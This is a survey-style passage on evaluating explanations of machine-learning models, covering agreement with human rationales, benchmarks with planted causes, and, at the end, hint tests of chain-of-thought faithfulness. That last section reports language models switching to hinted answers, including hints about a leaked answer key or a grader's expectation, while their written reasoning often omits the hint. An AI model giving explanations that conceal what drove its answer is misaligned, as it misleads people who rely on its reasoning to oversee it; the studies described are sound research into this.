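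A model could also predict well while disagreeing with people about the reasons. One model selected words from a film review and then classified the review from those words alone. Its classification score was above 0.91, but the F1 between the words it selected and those people marked was only about 0.3, whether or not it had been trained with human marks.

### What has changed since ERASER

ERASER's measures remain in use, and the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) presents them as the way to score plausibility. Work since ERASER has mainly changed where the reference marks come from and which texts they cover.

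*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) extends the comparison to medical coding, in which a model assigns standard diagnosis codes to a patient's record. Explanations drawn from the coding models agreed very poorly with the experts' marks. Highlighting medical terms linked to a code did better, and highlights from large language models did best. Highlights made without any information about how the coding model works can therefore match the experts' marks better than an explanation taken from that model.

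Language models now also produce the reference marks, so an explanation that scores well against them agrees with a model's imitation of human judgement. *Learning to Explain* (2026) and *LIME-LLM* (2026) describe the same procedure. The researchers first compared a language model's marks with human ones on hate speech, then refined the instructions with about 30 hand-marked examples for each new task, and finally had the model mark thousands of sentences. The model's F1 against human marks was 0.88 for finding what makes a sentence ungrammatical, but only 0.66 for sentiment in film reviews, where people had not marked 42% of the words it chose. The researchers also discarded every sentence that the model labelled wrongly, which probably removed many of the harder cases.

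### Written explanations and BLEU

Overlap works less well for written explanations, because two people with the same reason rarely write the same sentence. The best-known reference explanations are in *e-SNLI*, for which Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had people explain in their own words how two sentences relate. The dataset also includes highlighted words, which are the only part ERASER uses.

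Researchers have often compared models' explanations with such references using BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU calculates what share of an explanation's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and penalises explanations that are shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "a man playing guitar is making music":

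- "A man playing guitar is not making music" scores (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.59, although it states the opposite.
- "Someone who plays an instrument produces sound" scores 0, although it gives the same reason.

*Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls automatic scoring on e-SNLI unreliable because the wording of explanations varies so much. It notes that researchers instead randomly sample 50 to 100 explanations and compare them with the references by hand.

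Several studies have checked such scores against people's ratings. In *e-ViL* (2021), people rated 3,566 explanations that models had written about images. The best automatic measure had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. BLEU had no significant correlation with the ratings on one dataset, whose explanations were often speculative. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) found that, for explanations of hate speech, the single-word version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings of informativeness and 0.15 with their ratings of clarity. Newer measures that compare meaning did better.

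BLEU can work when explanations follow a fixed pattern. *GLUCOSE* (2020), a collection of explanations of story events, reports a correlation of 0.89 between BLEU scores and human ratings. Its explanations are semi-structured rules, which limits how differently two people can express the same idea, and the raters had been trained in the task.

### What agreement with people reveals about the model

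Jacovi and Goldberg argue that agreement with human reference answers measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. An explanation method has to work for wrong predictions too, but people who justify the correct label mark what the model *should* have used. If the model calls the film review negative because of "drags", a faithful explanation highlights "drags" and scores zero against the words people marked as reasons for "positive". Lyu and colleagues give the extreme example of a developer who asks people which features influenced their own decision and presents the answer as the model's explanation. This explanation would match human reasoning perfectly even though it has nothing to do with the model.

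The marks may not even show what caused the annotators' own judgements. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. Human rationales are also a poor guide to what models need. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that they do badly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness across several datasets. The survey infers that the rationales omit part of what is needed to explain a judgement, but the models may also have relied on words that no person would mark.

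One reply to this argument is that if a model uses the same reasons as people, the human marks do show what it used, and low overlap then counts against the explanation. According to DFKI's catalogue, the usual justification for assuming that the model shares people's reasons is that accurate predictions imply the intended reasons. The catalogue also relays a recommendation to score only correct and confident predictions. That excludes some clear model errors, but a spurious cue can make a model both correct and confident. The chest X-ray networks that did better without the lungs are a warning against inferring a model's reasons from its accuracy.

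Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, tested the link between accuracy and overlap directly. They trained a network to recognise lung conditions in X-rays, then trained two altered versions, one to produce saliency maps inside the regions that radiologists had outlined and the other to produce maps outside them. They explained all three networks with GradCAM. In the table, AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to one without it, and the hit rate is the result of the pointing game.

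| Network | Collapsed lung tissue: AUC | Hit rate | Widened central chest: AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Trained towards the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained away from the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Judged by these hit rates, GradCAM would seem good or useless depending on the network, although the networks were about equally accurate. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such scores mainly evaluate the model, or at best the model and the explanation method together. The scores may not do even that, because the training acted directly on the maps and may have moved the highlights without changing the evidence that the network used. The hit rates cannot show whether that evidence changed.

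The effect was usually smaller in their wider experiment, which combined three types of network with four other explanation methods. They measured the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell inside the outline, counting as many pixels as the outline contained. The average difference in this share between networks trained towards and away from the outlines ranged from about zero to 0.24, and the networks' accuracy sometimes differed considerably too. So similarly accurate networks do not always differ greatly in how much they use the marked region, but a developer cannot assume that an accurate network uses it.

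The reply therefore needs independent evidence of what the model uses. One way to get it is to plant a known cause of the model's predictions, which makes people's marks unnecessary. Another is to build a model that classifies a text using only words it has already selected. DeYoung and colleagues treat such selections as faithful by design, so comparing them with human marks tests whether the *model* chooses evidence as people do. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that faithfulness by design must itself be verified. The part that selects the words has read the whole text, so its choice of a word could depend on information that is not in the word itself.

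Agreement with people is a better measure when users want evidence for an answer and do not need to know how the model reached it. For example, a fact-checker who uses a model to find sentences that refute a claim can read those sentences and judge the claim directly.

### Several valid reasons and disagreeing annotators

Even as a measure of plausibility, overlap assumes that the reference contains the good reasons, but people can give the same label for different reasons. In one example from *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), the task was to decide whether a statement about a girl followed from a description, and then from a picture. Both times the answer was that the statement could be true or false. One explanation was that the girl was playing rather than learning a new program, and the other that her parents were not in the picture. An explanation based on the girl's activity would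 score badly against a reference based on her parents.

The reverse was rare in this study. Only 14 of 850 pairs of explanations had the same reason but different labels. In one pair, both explanations depended on whether the scene could be placed in Colorado, but one was labelled "undecided" and the other "contradiction".

Even people who agree on the reason may mark different words. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators received 201 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, each with its label and a written explanation, and highlighted the words that supported the explanation. Their highlights had an IoU of 0.89 with each other, but 0.66 and 0.71 with the original e-SNLI highlights. The higher agreement between the two annotators may partly reflect habits shared within a small team.

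Annotators disagree more on subjective questions. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied a collection of English social media posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. The IoU between annotators' marks was only 0.35. For one post attacking supporters of immigration, two annotators chose "hate speech" and one chose "offensive". All three marked "immigration" and "islamic", but only the one who chose "offensive" marked "idiot".

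Researchers usually keep the words that a majority marked, which gives six words in this post. Keeping every word that anyone marked gives nine. Suppose an explanation highlights exactly the eight words marked by the annotator who chose "offensive". Its F1 is 0.71 against the majority's six words and 0.94 against all nine, so the score depends on the rule for combining people's marks.

Muscato and colleagues also tried graded references, which weight each word by how many annotators marked it. Which version of a model appeared more plausible still depended on the measure. Training one model on all the words that anyone had marked, instead of on the majority's marks, raised its score from 0.14 to 0.50 on the F1 that counts only matches with enough IoU, but lowered its AUPRC from 0.75 to 0.24. Each model ran with a single random seed, so small differences in the study mean little, but these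 are large.

Some disagreement between annotators is error. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes a dataset designed to separate errors from real differences of opinion. Four annotators labeled about 500 sentence pairs and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. This can remove careless answers while keeping several valid reasons for the same item.

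### Ground truth as a human construction

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth in machine learning results from human choices and could have turned out differently. In a widely used dataset of mushrooms, someone assigned species of unknown edibility to the poisonous class, and later users cannot tell which species these were. A model trained to classify the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain reached 74% accuracy, which rose to 92% when researchers merged the types into five. The right set of types depends on which distinctions a mission planner needs.

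Human rationales involve similar choices. Annotators of e-SNLI had to highlight words in both sentences of a contradictory pair, but were allowed to highlight words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair. An explanation that highlights a relevant word in the first sentence of a neutral pair therefore loses precision, even if every annotator would have liked to mark that word.

Högberg and colleagues want researchers to document such choices, build several ground truths for the same task and compare the results. They argue that more data would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide what to collect and how to label it. Even so, careful marks are better references than careless ones, and a ranking of explanation methods deserves more trust if it holds under several reasonable references than if it depends on a single rule.

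They accept that this takes more work but consider it necessary. For explanations, the extra cost depends heavily on the expertise required. At the rates DeYoung and colleagues paid, a complete set of marks from another annotator would cost about $140 for 200 film reviews and about $1,600 for 125 articles on clinical trials.

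## Comparison with causes planted in the data or the network

Experimenters can test explanations without human marks by building a feature or a rule into the data or the network, so that they know what drives the output. An explanation that misses this planted cause is wrong, even if it looks sensible.

Adding a feature to the data does not guarantee that the network will use it. Suppose a developer adds a timestamp to every X-ray that shows cancer and to no others. A network trained on these images can reach perfect accuracy by using the timestamp, the tumours or both. If a saliency map then highlights a tumour, either the map is wrong or the network does not use the timestamp, and the developer cannot tell which.

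### Making a planted cause unavoidable

Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by making the tumours useless. They go through the dataset and keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5 this is a coin toss, so half of the images with tumours now have the label "healthy", and nothing in the original images predicts the new labels. A network that uses only the original features can expect an accuracy of at most

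p* = max(r, 1 − r)

which is 50% for the coin toss and 80% for r = 0.8.

They then alter the images to match the new labels, for instance by adding a timestamp to every image whose new label is "cancer". A network that scores well above p* is almost certainly using the timestamp rather than scoring well by luck. On 200 test images labeled by coin toss, a network that guesses has about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 60% right, and less than one chance in 10^43 of getting at least 95% right.

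The correct explanation covers every place where an alteration could appear, even where it is absent. For example, a network may predict "healthy" because the corner is empty, in which case the explanation should highlight the empty corner. If one class has a mark along the top edge and the other along the bottom, the correct region includes both edges in every image.

The score is the share of the total attribution that falls inside this region:

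Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_{i=1..D} |s_i|

Here F is the region, s_i is the score that the explanation gives to pixel i, and D is the number of pixels. For a nearly perfect network trained on coin-toss labels, Attr% should be close to 100%. For a feature unrelated to the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen images, Attr% should shrink towards zero as the network improves.

### Results on bird photographs and beer reviews

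Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of bird species that networks easily confuse. They trained 100 networks. For each one, they chose a random pair of similar species, assigned labels by coin toss and used one of five image alterations: blurring around the edges, a darkened centre, a colour shift in a vertical stripe, random pixels in a stripe, or a watermark. About 70 of the networks reached more than 95% accuracy. They explained these networks with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), GradCAM, LIME and SHAP (a family of methods that approximate Shapley values).

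No method consistently placed close to 100% of its total score inside the altered region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside the region when it covered 40% of the image. With random scores, about 40% would fall there, so SHAP gave a pixel inside the region roughly 3.3 times the score of a pixel outside it. SHAP's performance also depended heavily on the type of alteration. For watermarks, the share of its score inside the region rose steadily during training, as the network became more accurate and so more dependent on the watermark. For most other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy.

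The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they are more likely to mislead about why a network gave a negative answer. SHAP also did better on large watermarks than on small ones, although developers mostly need help finding artefacts that are hard to see.

In another experiment, the original features still helped predict the label. With r = 0.8, a network can reach at most 80% accuracy from the birds alone and 100% from the alteration. The alteration therefore adds 50 percentage points to the accuracy of random guessing when it is the only information, and at least 20 points when the rest of the image is also available. The Shapley value averages these two contributions, so the alteration receives at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70% of the credit. In general, the alteration's minimum share for a network with perfect accuracy is 1.5 − r. SHAP is meant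 to approximate Shapley values, but its attributions followed the expected decline with increasing r only for watermarks, not for the other alterations.

A map with a low Attr% can still be useful, because a small mark can stand out to a viewer even when it receives little of the total attribution. If a watermark covers 2% of the pixels and each of them scores ten times as high as a pixel elsewhere, Attr% is only (2 × 10) / (2 × 10 + 98 × 1), or about 17%, but the watermark is the brightest part of the map.

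For text, Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network's accuracy exceeded 97%, which was possible only by using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention, and an average of 10.3% over 11 training runs. One likely reason is that this network computes its attention weights from internal states that already contain information about neighbouring words, so it can pick up an article's influence at a different position, and the weights then direct readers to the wrong words.

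A harder version of the test added decoys. The articles in one half of each review depended on the label, while those in the other half were all the same randomly chosen article. When the second half was the informative one, the decoys and the informative articles each received roughly 12% of the attention. Models that first select a rationale and then classify from it did much better. In the simpler test, almost all of them selected articles nearly perfectly. With decoys present, almost all the words they selected were still articles, but one type of model often picked decoys and missed informative articles.

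### Truth about the data and truth about the model

Whether a planted feature is informative about the label is separate from whether the network uses it. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish ground truth about how the data arose from ground truth about what influences the model's output.

A small example shows how far the two can diverge. Haufe and colleagues introduced it in 2014, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed it mathematically. The label z is either 1 or −1, and the model receives two measurements:

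x1 = z + η

x2 = η

where η is random noise. One can think of x1 as a microphone that records a voice together with a hum, and x2 as a second microphone that records only the hum. On its own, x2 says nothing about the label. But if z = 1 and η = −3, then x1 = −2, which wrongly suggests a label of −1, while x1 − x2 = 1 gives the right answer. The best linear model therefore has the weights 1 and −1. A feature like x2, which is unrelated to the label but helps the model to cancel noise in another feature, is called a suppressor.

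Wilming and colleagues then analysed a more general case, in which the noise in the two measurements has standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation of c. The best weights are

w1 = α and w2 = −α · c · s1/s2, with α = 1/√(1 + (c · s1/s2)²)

If c · s1/s2 is greater than 2, the uninformative feature receives more than twice the weight of the informative one. The researchers also derived what common explanation methods would report. For c = 0.8 and s1 = s2 = 1, their formulas give these scores:

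| Method | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| Deletion (rise in squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero) | 1.12 | 0.39 |
| Permutation (rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled) | 2.34 | 0.78 |

SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients also assign importance to x2. The methods that assign it zero importance use statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output.

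Wilming and colleagues define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so they count any credit given to x2 as a mistake. However, a faithful explanation should credit x2, because the output changes whenever x2 does. An explanation that left it out would not show that the model fails if the second microphone breaks.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that changing a suppressor can change the model's prediction without changing the real-world outcome, so a person who takes the explanation as advice on what to change would be misled. A scientist using a model to study a disease needs an explanation that is correct about the data, while a developer repairing the model needs one that is correct about the model. A benchmark that tests for one of these can give a low score to a method that gets the other right.

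This affects how to read *XAI-TRIS*, a benchmark whose ground truth comes from the data. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) trained networks to recognise T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds, and counted only the pixels of the shapes as correct. In one version they smoothed the noise, so that background pixels resembled the noise over the shape and a network could use them to cancel it. The explanation methods' scores then fell in most cases. In two of the four tasks, an edge detector with no access to the network beat nearly all of the sixteen explanation methods.

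The methods compared poorly with an edge detector, but some of their apparent errors may be correct, because the networks may have used the background. Clark and colleagues advise caution about one of the two tasks, in which the shapes stood out unusually clearly. They also note that a network may use only part of a shape, so one of their measures penalises only credit assigned outside the shape.

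Suppressors may also have lowered some of the scores in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. To judge whether the centre of a photograph is unnaturally dark, a network can compare it with the surroundings, which do not predict the label on their own but indicate how bright the centre should be. A map that credits the surroundings could therefore be faithful and still have an Attr% below 100%. This objection applies less to watermarks, because a network can recognise one without using the rest of the image.

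Nobody knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the effect as hard to estimate and likely to differ considerably between fields.

### Measuring the effect of each part

To obtain a truth about the model, experimenters can also measure what each part of an input does to the output. Hesse and colleagues did this in 2023 with *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-generated birds. Each of its 50 classes has its own combination of parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe it, the importance of part j is the drop in the model's score when the experimenter removes that part:

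g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

This deletion test has better conditions than one that uses photographs. When a bird's wing is removed from a computer-generated scene, the image can show the background that the wing was hiding, which is unknown in a photograph. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the network has already seen images like the altered ones. Since the scores come from the network itself, they remain valid even when the network is inaccurate or relies on the wrong parts.

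The problem of the OR function remains, however. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the bird, both receive a "true" importance of zero.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre. For tables, they trained a network on three numerical features and measured how its output changed when one feature fell by one step on a 100-step scale. To compare an explanation with the truth, they took the smaller of the true and explained importance scores for each feature and added these up. If both sets of scores sum to 1, a perfect match gives 1.

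| Data | Methods tested | Lowest average similarity | Highest average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 6 | 0.29 (LIME) | 0.38 (DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) |
| Time series | 5 | 0.01 (KernelSHAP) | 0.52 (RISE) |
| Tables | 6 | 0.56 (LIME) | 0.98 (Gradient) |

RISE hides random parts of the input and measures how the output changes. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from samples.

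The result for silhouettes depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity but the highest score, 0.93, on a measure of how well a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. LIME first divides the image into segments, which kept it from assigning importance to the empty background, but it did not distribute importance correctly among the parts of the bird.

The gradient's near-perfect score on tables is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient is almost the same quantity as the truth it is tested against. The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, and the truth in this test is the response to a change of one hundredth of the scale. Integrated Gradients instead compares the input with one where every feature is zero, and it scored 0.64. Even an exact measurement of the model's behaviour therefore favours methods that define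 importance in the same way.

### Networks built to follow a known procedure

Designing the training data does not guarantee which features a network will use. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that left out the central objects would have been correct, but its recall would have been lower when measured against all the objects meant to matter.

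Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of several designed datasets, including the one by Zhou and colleagues. It is weaker against Attr%, which requires the attribution to lie inside the planted region but not to cover all of it.

Their solution is to set the network's weights by hand. The network receives an image with patches of several colours on a plain background, and its task is to name the patch colour that covers the most pixels. It has to recognise exact colour values, which it does with a standard operation called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers x, the following unit gives 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise:

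I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

Two such units together detect a single number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

For N = 5, this gives 1 − 0 = 1 when x = 5 and 1 − 1 = 0 when x = 7. The network adds the outputs of three such detectors, one each for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, and subtracts 2, so the result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in a patch therefore counts equally for its own colour and against the others, and the background does not count.

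Knowing the ground truth let Zhang and colleagues trace failures to particular settings. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, an image that stands for the absence of information, and users often choose black. The method failed the test with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a grey only 20 steps lighter on a scale of 255. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, found the relevant pixels but was often wrong about whether they counted for or against the answer.

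The same network allowed the researchers to check three automatic tests of faithfulness. One of them deletes the highest-ranked pixels, another inserts them into a blank image, and the third, Sensitivity-N, checks whether the scores of groups of pixels match the effect of removing those groups. Zhang and colleagues ranked the explanation methods by each test and compared the ranking with the one based on the known truth. They did this for the plain network and for a version that responded erratically to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings:

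| Test | Plain network | Network with erratic responses |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The unfamiliar colours made all three tests less accurate, and the insertion ranking became almost unrelated to the truth. Insertion and deletion were only moderately accurate even on the plain network.

Researchers have applied the same idea to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, is a compiler that translates a short program, such as one for sorting a list, into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which internal part carries out each step. Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, instead contains networks trained so that their internal parts follow the steps of a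 known program. Both mainly test explanations of a network's internal parts, whereas tests of written explanations often plant the cause in a prompt.

### How a planted truth can be wrong

Many benchmarks with planted causes use graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. An experimenter generates a random graph and attaches a small pattern, called a motif, that determines the label. A common motif is the "house", a square with a triangle on top. An explanation scores well if it highlights the motif.

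Faber and colleagues challenged this practice in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several of their objections. Suppose a network has to distinguish graphs with motif A from graphs with motif B. It can look only for B and use a constant in its formula to answer "A" by default. Motif A then plays no part in the prediction, so an explanation that doesn't highlight it is correct. A network may also have learned the task badly, in which case a faithful explanation will not match the motif.

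A useless explanation can also earn a high score. In some benchmarks, picking a node's nearest neighbours or the best-connected nodes recovers the planted answer without using the neural network. A method that does something equally trivial would appear to explain the network well.

The motif may also be larger than the network needs. If a network recognises the house by its roof alone, an explanation that correctly highlights only the roof has lower recall because it omits the rest of the house. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists synthetic data generation as one of three areas with common pitfalls, along with the evaluation measures and the final presentation of the explanation.

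Other graphs contain more than one sufficient cause. In a standard dataset of molecules, a carbon ring with an NH₂ or NO₂ chemical group is a valid reason to predict that a molecule causes mutations. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) therefore compare an explanation with every valid answer and keep the best score, so that a method doesn't lose marks for choosing one valid reason over another. But if a molecule contains both groups and the network uses only NO₂, an explanation that highlights NH₂ receives full marks even though it is unfaithful to the network.

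Experimenters may also overlook a valid rule. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a second rule that predicts the label perfectly in three of four graph datasets with planted motifs. In one, the label depends on whether a graph contains a house or a ring of five nodes. The house has six edges and the ring has five. In these graphs of 25 nodes, the extra edge raises the average number of connections per node from 2.00 to 2.08. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly from this average without recognising either shape.

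Fontanesi and colleagues trained three types of network on this dataset, and all three reached 100% accuracy. They then scored explanations from Integrated Gradients against both rules. For the second rule, they counted nodes with more than three connections as the correct answer. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what random explanations achieve:

| Network | Match with the planted motif | Match with the well-connected nodes |
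|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GIN | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GC | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The method's explanations match the official answer perfectly for GIN but only moderately well for GESN. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN had learned the second rule, so the explanations of GESN were right where they differed from the official answer.

This conclusion relies on the explanations that the benchmark was supposed to test. On another of the datasets, Integrated Gradients matched the well-connected nodes almost perfectly for all three networks, and Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this partly to how gradients behave on graphs whose nodes have no informative features. One could check more directly by adding an edge elsewhere in a graph with a ring, so that its average matches that of a graph with a house, and seeing whether the prediction changes. But the second rule exists whether or not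 the explanations are right, because the averages of the two classes do not overlap.

Coin-toss labels alone would not prevent this mistake. They make everything in the data before the alteration useless for prediction, but the alteration can add more than one clue. Attaching a house, for example, adds both a shape and an edge. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by counting every pixel that an alteration can change as part of the correct region. For the average number of connections, this region would be the whole graph, so every explanation would score 100%.

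### From planted causes to natural models

Failing a planted test is stronger evidence than passing one. Zhang and colleagues explain that if a method is supposed to be faithful for a whole class of networks, one network on which it fails refutes that claim, while success on a few networks cannot prove it. The refutation holds only if the test network belongs to the class. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues gave their network 17 layers and a conventional structure, but they acknowledge that it does not fully resemble a trained network.

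Results from one artificial test do not seem to carry over well to another. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, SHAP worked much better for watermarks than for other alterations. Gradients came first on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tables, but on silhouettes they separated important pixels from random ones no better than chance. Clark and colleagues found that two methods designed to ignore suppressors did well on a linear task but worse when the shapes could move and rotate. Agarwal and colleagues found that explanations of graph networks were much less faithful when the planted motif was a house than when it was a triangle. If a ranking changes from one planted cause to the next, there is little reason to expect it to hold for causes that nobody planted.

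Planted causes are also simpler than most natural ones. A watermark sits in one place and is enough on its own to determine the prediction. A network that diagnoses pneumonia may combine faint textures across both lungs with the outline of the heart, so that no small set of pixels is the cause of its diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues suggest using image generators and language models to plant more realistic features, which would make the tests more like such cases.

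Some faults found in artificial settings also seem to occur elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues applied DeepSHAP to a network trained on ordinary photographs, and it again gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. However, nobody knows which pixels that network used, so the similar result does not confirm that the signs were wrong.

The most defensible use of a planted cause is to test an explanation method before applying it to a particular task. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train a network that is certain to use a known feature and check whether their explanation method finds it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* similarly recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

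A developer who worries that a network relies on timestamps could take X-rays without any, assign their labels at random, add timestamps according to the labels and train a network of the same type on these images. If the saliency maps don't highlight the timestamps, the developer should not trust them to show whether the real network relies on timestamps. If they do highlight them, that supports using the maps to look for visible stamps, but not for traces of image compression.

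The rehearsal would still be easier than the real task, because its network would depend entirely on the stamp, whereas the real network might use it only a little. Setting r to 0.8 would make the rehearsal more realistic, but the developer would then know only the minimum share of credit that the stamp should receive. The rehearsal mainly requires computing time for another network, since nobody has to mark any images.

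## Written explanations checked against known causes

Adding a sentence to a question can be enough to change a language model's answer, so researchers can create a known cause without training a new network. They then check whether the model's written explanation mentions the added sentence. Most of these tests examine chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers.

### The hint test

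*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the idea with a question about whether 3! (three factorial) equals (A) 3 or (B) 6. The model multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 and answers B. When the experimenter asks again and adds that the suggested answer is A, the model writes that 3! = 3 and answers A. The suggestion changed the answer, but the model's explanation presents the new answer as the result of arithmetic.

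A hint test repeats this with many questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the explanations in these cases acknowledge the hint.

acknowledgement rate = switches with an acknowledged hint / all switches

Papers usually call this the faithfulness rate, although it concerns only one cause.

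Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the design in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They suggested an answer to the models, gave them worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), or edited questions to invite a stereotype. The models' answers changed, but their explanations did not mention the influence.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to apply the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

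Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several flagship models from late 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 on general academic subjects and 198 on graduate-level science. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. One kind of hint only moved that answer to position A and rarely had any effect, so the main results cover the other five. These produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. The table also gives the results of a second method of judging:

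| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
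| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's, nearly twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed since the earlier test. A higher rate in a newer study is therefore poor evidence that models now disclose their reasons more often.

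### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The two methods give different results because they count different things. In the first, Sonnet 4 read every case and judged whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. The second searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours A, says it will work out the answer itself, and then argues for A. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence might not.

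The choice of method also affects which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the twelve by Sonnet 4's judgements (68.3%) and first by the second method (98.9%). For the professor hints, Young reports a kappa as low as 0.06 between methods, so they agreed hardly more often than by chance.

A model may also switch answers for reasons unrelated to the hint's content, since any change to a prompt can alter the answer. Suppose this produced a switch to the hinted answer in 2% of the 5,976 runs for each kind of hint, or about 120 runs. These would make up 18% of the switches for the earlier-conversation hint but only 4% for the answer-key hint. If none of these 120 explanations mentioned the hint, excluding them would raise the share that do from 35.5% to about 43% for the earlier-conversation hint and from 79.4% to about 82% for the answer-key hint. Chance switches therefore lower the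 rate most for hints that cause few switches, but at 2% they would not explain the difference between these two hints.

The test can also score a model too highly. Young judged only the cases in which the hint had changed the answer, so a model that attributed every answer to the hint, even when the hint had no effect, would score 100%. In the terms used for highlighted words, the acknowledgement rate is a kind of recall. To measure precision as well, researchers would have to count how often explanations attribute an answer to a hint that made no difference.

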